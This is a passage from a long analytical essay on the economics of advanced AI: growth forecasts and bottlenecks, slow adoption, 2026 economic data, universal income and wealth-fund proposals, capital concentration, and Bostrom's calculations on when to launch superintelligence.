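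They then assumed less favourable conditions, in which investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was still 12% a year, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

However, the standard version also predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly eighty times what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest that year. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, though they think it is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Another explanation is that *GATE* makes two assumptions that investors have good reason to doubt: that AI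 can replace physical workers without robots, and that enough compute will eventually automate any task. The model is more useful for showing that moderate bottlenecks don't automatically prevent fast growth than for predicting when that growth will come.

### Ordinary workers or genius researchers

Amodei and Hassabis expect most of AI's benefits to come through research. Erdil and Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American output per hour grew by 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that private and public research produced about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on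 research labour, so they expect automating general labour to be more valuable.

They also doubt that research will be automated first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the fourteen tasks in a medical scientist's job. The others include preparing tissue samples and running studies. An AI able to do the whole job could probably already do most other jobs, so they expect waves of ordinary automation before any great acceleration in science.

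The past contribution of research to growth may be a poor guide to the future, though. If AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold without changing other work, research could contribute far more than it did when its budget grew by a few percent a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating only research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

The evidence since then is mixed. AI has proved hundreds of mathematical results without a visible effect on economic output, which fits Erdil's view that mathematics is one of hundreds of inputs. But METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that at least one kind of research can speed up well before AI takes over most ordinary jobs.

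According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Besiroglu have timelines of 2045 or later and expect the economy to double every year after that. Barnett wants full automation, expects it fairly soon, and predicts faster progress than Erdil does. Yet in the 2025 discussion he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% if AI could match people at everything using roughly as much computation as the brain.

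### Tasks that hold up the rest

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what people now call the cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the fast one's products become cheaper and spending shifts toward the slow one. Farming, for example, used to employ most people, but farmers became so productive that it is now a small part of rich economies. The economy's growth therefore depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

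Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation, arguing that if every task is essential, being extremely good at some of them soon stops helping. The fastest computers perform about 10¹¹ times as many calculations per second as those of the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Even a superintelligence might run short of discoveries, they write, because it could be better at finding them but wouldn't change what there is to find.

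Jones and Tonetti calculate how much such bottlenecks matter. Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and leaves the others alone. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where "share" is the fraction of GDP that people spent on those tasks beforehand. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks are as useless without each other as left and right shoes. At one, infinite productivity at any single task makes output infinite. The formula gives these increases in output:

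| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work, about a third of GDP | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% of GDP | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, at which even infinitely productive office work would be worth only about nine years of ordinary growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure something slightly different, which is how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Nobody has measured the right figure for an economy with AGI.

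The two pairs of economists also differ about where displaced workers go. With σ at 0.5, automating 90% of the economy raises output tenfold by Jones and Tonetti's formula, but a hundredfold by Erdil and Besiroglu's. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure is ten times larger because they assume that everyone moves into the remaining tenth of tasks, which then has ten times as many workers. Retraining office workers as electricians and nurses would take years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the short run and the larger one to the long run.

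Jones and Tonetti also project that growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. The historical side of this work is shaky because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated. By their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

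Optimists object mainly to the choice of scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, well above even the computer-industry scenario. AGI that matched people at nearly all cognitive work would by definition break with the historical pattern, so the 2.5% projection applies to a weaker technology. But physical tasks would remain, and AGI alone can't do them.

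Bottlenecks may limit harm much less than they limit growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that one broken link makes a chain useless, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage without automating anything else. If so, the harms that safety-focused people fear could arrive long before the wealth that optimists predict.

### Why adoption could be slow

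In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%. The result was a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year.

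Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs came from early studies of chatbots. Models now finish software tasks that take people hours, so AI probably affects more tasks, and saves more on each, than he assumed. He also estimated the effect over ten years of a tool that helps with some tasks, so his result is weak evidence about the effect of machines that could replace workers altogether.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates progress in AI models from the building of useful products, and both from the time people and organisations take to change how they work. New models can appear every few months without speeding up the later stages, and the same argument would apply to much better AI. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains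 came when they redesigned the building around many small motors and reorganised the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and airlines need evidence that a system is reliable in their own conditions. They also think people will still do much of the work of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, similarly argued on the podcast Empiricrafting that fitting AI into organisations is now what limits its value.

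Optimists can reply that an AI able to do a whole job is easier to adopt than electricity was. A firm would give it an email account and instructions, as it does with a new employee, and new firms could start without old habits to change. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is some evidence for this view. It shows strong demand, but the two companies' combined $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output, too little to show that AI has transformed the economy yet.

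Governments could also slow adoption on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and military power. They cite England, which from the 1780s banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The comparison is weaker for AI in the near future, since the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, and say that visible alignment failures might frighten governments into acting.

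### The economy in 2026

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). That was nearly twice the previous quarter's rate, but swings of this size are common, and growth had also reached 4% in the spring of 2025 before falling to 0.2% by the end of that year.

Much of the strength came from building AI, not from using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the government's first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% rate and software investment at 9.6%. Home building shrank as data centres competed with it for resources, and imports of chips reduced the total. GDP includes a data centre when it is built, whether or not its computers prove useful. The 4.3% figure is therefore evidence that companies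 expect a great deal from AI, but it doesn't show whether automated labour makes an economy grow faster.

Output per hour is a better test, because it should rise when machines take over tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), found that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. That rules out a large effect on the whole economy so far. The figure can't show what would happen if AI did most jobs, because AI still does only a small part of the work in most jobs.

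Programming is the one occupation where AI has already spread widely enough to test the bottleneck argument. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise. But a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

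Those numbers are roughly what one would expect if writing code were a little over a third of the work of releasing software and nothing else got faster. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by less than 60%. This is good evidence for bottlenecks when AI does part of a job, but weaker evidence about AGI, which could also do the design, testing and review.

Economists still expect little change in growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, run from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of between 1.7% and 2.0%.

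Economists gave a 14% chance to extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents who assumed such progress still forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050. In this scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If those tasks exclude a few essential ones, 3.5% is a reasonable guess. If AI eventually surpasses people at nearly all tasks, and the machines are cheap and durable, the growth equation gives a figure several times higher.

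Growth over the next few years will test some of the models more clearly. World growth anywhere near 23% in 2027 would strongly support the standard version of *GATE*, while ordinary growth would confirm its makers' doubts about it. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, American growth exceeds 6% by 2030. If it doesn't, that would count against rapid automation of the whole economy by that date, but not against explosive growth later, because Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth only once AI can replace nearly all workers.

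## What would become cheap, what would stay scarce and who would be paid

Even if the economy grew very fast, it would be unclear what an ordinary person could afford. Optimists promise abundance, a state in which goods, services, knowledge and health are cheap enough for nearly everyone to have plenty. Wages, including those paid by suppliers, make up much of the price of most things, so optimists expect prices to fall towards the cost of energy and raw materials once machines do the work. But people who live on wages would lose their income at the same time, and they would need some other source of money to buy even cheap goods.

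### The price argument

Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler made an early version of the argument in their 2012 book *Abundance*. They thought that many things are scarce only because people lack the means to obtain them. Aluminium is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, but it was a luxury until the 1880s, when electrolysis made it cheap to extract. Diamandis and Kotler added up the original prices of the devices that a smartphone replaces, such as video-conferencing equipment and satellite navigation, and got more than $900,000. Software can fall further in price than aluminium because copying it costs almost nothing, while electricity still makes up roughly a third of the cost of smelting aluminium.

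Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) extends the argument to all goods. Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price at that pace for decades. If robots build a house on land the buyer already owns, using solar power and materials they mine on the spot, the house costs little more than renting the robots, and the rent is low too if other robots made them.

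Take a new house that sells for $500,000, split into invented but plausible amounts:

| Part of the price | Today | No human labour anywhere | The same, but land doubles in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $120,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Labour on site and in the builder's office | $170,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Robot rental | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Materials | $150,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Energy | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
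| Permits, fees and inspections | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $260,000 | $380,000 |

Materials and energy get cheaper because their prices also include the wages of loggers, drivers and factory workers. Removing all of that labour cuts the price of the house by 48%, but halving the price every two years would bring it down to about $15,600 within a decade, an eighth of what the land alone costs today. Altman's example leaves out the cost of land because his buyer already owns it. Elsewhere in the essay he assumes that American land will double in value in ten years. If this plot doubles too, the house ends up only 24% cheaper.

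The price of a medical consultation could fall much further than the price of a house, because a consultation needs little land and most of the bill pays for people's time. The remaining cost would depend largely on rules about who may prescribe drugs and who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. Governments can change those rules, but the rules won't change automatically when machines get cheaper.

Altman acknowledged that housing, healthcare and higher education had become more expensive in America while televisions got cheaper. In a seminar published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, said that Baumol's cost disease could keep healthcare and education from improving as fast as computers. He thought Altman could still claim to be right if productivity doubled every four years in just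 half of the economy.

### What machines can't make more of

Good locations are scarce even though land is plentiful. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City buyers pay mainly to be near other people. Trammell and Patel expect being near others to matter less after automation, whereas Altman expects land to become more valuable. Both could be right about different plots, since people without jobs would have less reason to live near offices but as much reason as before to live near a beach.

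Status is scarce by definition, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Altman told the GovAI seminar that the desire for status is unlimited, and that people with more money than they can spend still try to buy it. Musk likes to say that he can't buy a better phone than anyone else, which illustrates abundance but also explains why a phone brings its owner little prestige. As ordinary goods get cheaper, people will have more money left to bid against each other for the best view or a place at a famous school.

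Human attention is limited by the number of hours in a day. An AI may be a better teacher or therapist than any person, but some people will still want another human to spend time on them. Altman expects many future jobs to come from this demand. Chess partly supports his view. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s and people still watch humans play, but few players make a living from it.

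### Altman's fund

Altman thought most people would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt, because power would shift from workers to owners of capital. He proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment from the fund in cash and shares.

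He put American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, less a 15% drop caused by the tax:

1. The company tax raises $100 trillion × 0.85 × 2.5%, or about $2.1 trillion a year.
2. The land tax raises $60 trillion × 0.85 × 2.5%, or about $1.3 trillion.
3. Shared among 250 million adults, the total comes to about $13,600 each, which Altman gives as $13,500.

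That was slightly above the official American poverty line for a single person in 2021. But more than 60% of it would be in shares, so anyone who relied on the payment would have to sell them. If people kept their shares, the public would own over a fifth of every large company after ten years, but poorer people would probably sell theirs to richer ones. Altman would stop people from selling or borrowing against future payments, but he says nothing about shares they have already received.

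Gale loved the idea of making everyone an owner, but expected the wealthy to move their money into things the tax didn't cover, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman told the seminar to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his economic and policy ones were "probably bad". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Altman no longer thought fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI's computing power.

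### Musk's universal high income

Musk promises much more, with much less explanation. In 2016 he predicted a universal basic income, and in 2023 he changed this to a "universal high income". Gioino (2026) reports in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* that in December 2026 he called it a "universal epic income" and said it would arrive in five to ten years and let anyone visit the Moon or Mars. He has not explained how governments would pay for this income.

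Musk thinks federal payments are the best response to unemployment caused by AI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*马斯克提出“全民史诗级收入*, 2026). He says they won't cause inflation, because robots will increase the supply of goods faster than the government increases the supply of money. This works for goods that robots can make, but the extra money would still push up the price of things whose supply robots can't increase, such as houses on the beach.

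The interviewer Tim Pool asked Musk where the average person would get the money to be his customer. Musk replied that people could rent robots, and that a contractor with a team of 20 would earn 20 times as much. That might be true for the first contractor to try it. Once all contractors can rent 20 robots, they will undercut each other until the work pays little more than the rent. Customers will benefit from the lower prices, but the contractors won't get rich, and people with no income still won't be able to afford to hire them.

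The timetable is also very ambitious. Tesla, Musk's car and robot company, started early production of its Optimus robot in October and aims to make about 20,000 a week, or roughly a million a year, by the end of 2027. Musk expects billions of robots within 10 to 15 years. Even two billion in 15 years would require an average of about 133 million a year. He admits that the physical world changes more slowly than the digital one.

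### The proposals of 2026

During 2026 the argument moved from essays into policy proposals, and several of them would give the public a stake in AI companies:

- **OpenAI** proposed a public wealth fund in April that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". They also include taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).
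- **Altman** later floated the idea that each leading AI company should give 5% of its shares, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake.
- **Bernie Sanders**, the left-wing senator, introduced a bill in June that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock, once, to a sovereign wealth fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs. In a survey described in Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026), 69% of respondents supported a transfer of that size.
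- **Amodei** suggested a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that he would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also wants incentives for employers to keep their staff.

These stakes in OpenAI are small compared with Altman's original plan. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) values the company at $850bn. At that price, a 5% stake would be worth $170 for each of 250 million adults, and a 50% stake $1,700. Those are one-off amounts of stock, and the yearly dividends would be much smaller. Altman's proposed 2021 fund could offer $13,500 a year only because it would have taxed every large company and all private land. A fund that owns only AI companies could match that if those companies came to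 dominate the economy, as their leaders predict.

Taxes on automated labour have a different problem, which is defining what to tax. Gale called Bill Gates's earlier proposal for a robot tax "a really bad idea" because he couldn't see how to define a robot without including washing machines and personal computers.

Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want the public as a shareholder for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that pays its citizens from AI shares would lose money whenever it slowed AI down, which should worry safety-focused people even if they like the payments.

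### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel give the most detailed argument that automation would concentrate wealth. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so as the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If machines needed no workers, this would no longer happen, and nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital.

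They measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and all capital became equally productive, incomes would be as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

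Trammell and Patel expect the real outcome to be worse than 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ageing house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots. Many of the most valuable AI companies are private, so small investors can't buy their shares. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have caught up with rich ones mainly by giving their workers better equipment.

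Their main remedy is a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. It would have to be global because investors can easily build their next factory in another country, especially when the factory doesn't need local workers. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year by reinvesting the profits there.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but says it will approach 100% only under extreme conditions. Either people's work must have no value in any task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it already exists. Rapid obsolescence makes the second condition harder to meet. If machines lose 30% of their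 value a year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must always earn at least 33% a year.

That is a good objection to the claim about the very long run, but it doesn't much help optimists who expect explosive growth. Growth of 30% a year would require returns far above 33%, so Albrecht's condition would hold for as long as that growth lasted.

He objects that the tax would lead people to save less. Companies would then have fewer machines and pay lower wages, so workers would bear much of the cost. This matters a lot while most people live on wages, but if wages had shrunk to a twentieth of all income, people would lose little from a further cut and could gain much more from the payments the tax funded. Albrecht also mentions the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion of taxing consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out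 equally, could share income without discouraging saving, but they say very few people would still own the machines.

### Whether people would keep political power

All these plans require governments to stay willing to pay people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments could lose that willingness even if no AI turns against its makers. Governments currently need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need them as workers and customers. These needs give people influence even where the law gives them little. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, and those that depend less on people may outcompete the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe.

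Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Several pay their citizens generously while allowing them little say in government, since the money comes from oil rather than taxes on work. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so a state's source of income doesn't fully determine how it treats its people.

Trammell and Patel argue, in reply for the optimists, that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy very widely. Societies would then have to find a safer way of giving everyone real power, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit. They also think democracies could redistribute wealth more easily, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work. The example of pensioners supports this more hopeful view, since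 they do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

However, pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and the police and soldiers who enforce election results are themselves citizens. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without popular support. People would therefore be much safer if, while governments still needed them, they secured their shares and control over the army. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticizes the scenario for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost influence. People might notice and resist long before they lost the power to do so.

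### Pay and jobs so far

American workers' share of income has fallen since around 2000, but most of the decline happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in non-farm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, at that point the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share had been above 60% around 2000.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the payroll records of millions of Americans to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. But in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official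 records and ruled out average effects larger than 1% on pay or hours.

Both results could be right. A company can stop hiring graduates without cutting anyone's pay, so average pay among existing workers would hardly change. But the American result could have other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies having hired too many people during the pandemic. Both studies cover much weaker AI than the models of late 2026.

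Forecasts of job losses disagree even more. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number to appear, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security*. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Governments have mostly planned for something like the German figure. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) notes that a recent British report on youth unemployment assumes there will be plenty of jobs and that the report offers no alternative if there aren't.

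### Life without necessary work

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only 15 hours a week. People became about as rich as he expected but kept working more than that, partly because they wanted things he hadn't imagined. Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that the technical and political problems have been solved, so machines can do everything and everyone has enough, and asks what would then give life purpose.

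Losing paid work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, is the easier part of the problem, since people could spend their time on learning, sport and their children. In deep redundancy, much of that also loses its practical purpose. Nobody needs to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brain, or to exercise if a drug keeps them fit. A robot might even look after a child better than the parents could.

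Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs to move a ball they could carry to the hole. Other purposes would come from relationships and traditions. These would survive because a machine can't keep a person's promise for them or take their place with a friend who wants their company. Human attention stays scarce for the same reason.

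Some evidence suggests that people could adapt to life without jobs. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days changed very little. Much of their unhappiness had apparently come from not having a job when others expected them to, and retirement removed that expectation. But those pensioners had grown up expecting to work and lived among people who still did, so their experience is a weaker guide to a world in which nobody has ever needed to work.

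## Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

Optimists argue that delaying AGI out of caution would itself cause deaths, because people who die before AGI arrives will miss the cures and abundance it would bring. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AGI would eventually prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would delay every later cure by a year, and tens of millions of people would die who would otherwise have lived.

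The same arithmetic can support caution. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, which is more than the number of people who die in a year. On a simple count of deaths, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

### A test that permits a 97% risk

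Bostrom is one of the best-known writers on extinction, yet he makes the most careful version of the argument for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something if medicine stays as it is. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

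People alive now have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, because ageing proved hard to stop, the same test would give

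(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%

The limit depends only on the ratio between the two lifespans. Since 1,400 is 35 times 40, people can accept a risk of death of up to 34 in 35 without lowering their life expectancy. At a 96% risk, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, even though the launch would most likely kill everyone immediately.

Only very strong doubt that success would bring such long lives would change this result much. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79%. The small chance of an enormous lifespan accounts for most of this average because the test gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one.

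Unequal access weakens the argument more. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would fall to roughly 1 in 80,000. Other readers objected that death is the worst outcome the test includes, when a badly aligned superintelligence, or its owners, might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

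The test also compares launching now with never launching. Few people propose never launching, so a more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

### How long it pays to wait

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

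p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small.

If launching AGI carries a 20% risk of death, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year cuts it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the overall chance of survival by two points. The gain and the loss are about equal, and by the exact formula, the best time to launch is when the risk is 19%.

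The table gives the best waiting times for several starting risks. A reader found a misprint in the published entry for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, so this table uses the corrected figure of 31.4 years.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None | None |
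| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk hardly falls, people die during the wait and the launch is barely safer. If it falls very fast, a year or two of waiting is enough. Long waits are best at rates in between, where each extra year still lowers the risk by a worthwhile amount. But if the risk starts at 50%, people facing very slow progress launch at once with a 50% chance of extinction, while people with very fast progress launch after 1.7 years with a chance of about 1%.

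### What a distant year of life is worth

Many people care less about a year of life in the far future than about next year. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year, on top of the chance that a person will have died by then. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the one people already have, instead of 35 times as much.

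Bostrom also supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, which makes people more eager to reach it. Finally, he assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so counting every year equally can't be right. He uses a figure from health economics under which doubling the amount of life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable.

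The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The limits in the second column follow from his formulas, and the waiting times are his.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if safety never improves | Wait from 20%, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50%, falling 1% a year | Wait from 50%, falling 10% a year | Wait from 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | None | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
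| Plus a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| Plus extra years losing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom says these refinements don't overturn the basic result. That is true of the best waiting times when safety improves by 10% a year, but not when it improves by 1%. At the slower rate, with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait goes from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to four years.

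A better future after AGI strengthens the case for building it sooner, but only up to a point. Once that future is good enough, people mainly want to maximize their chance of reaching it, which can mean waiting. With a 3% discount rate and a risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile if the risk is above about 34%, no matter how good the future would be.

The allowance for each extra year of life being worth less than the one before may also be too small. With that allowance and no discounting of future years, someone with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of instant death in exchange for a 50% chance of living about 102 more years. Probably few people would take that bet.

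### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes available, followed by slower gains as the easier improvements run out.

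In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. For the next three and a half months it falls at a rate of 70% a year, then at 25% for a year, at 5% for five years and at 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%:

1. It is 39% when AGI arrives.
2. After three and a half months of studying the finished system, it is 27%.
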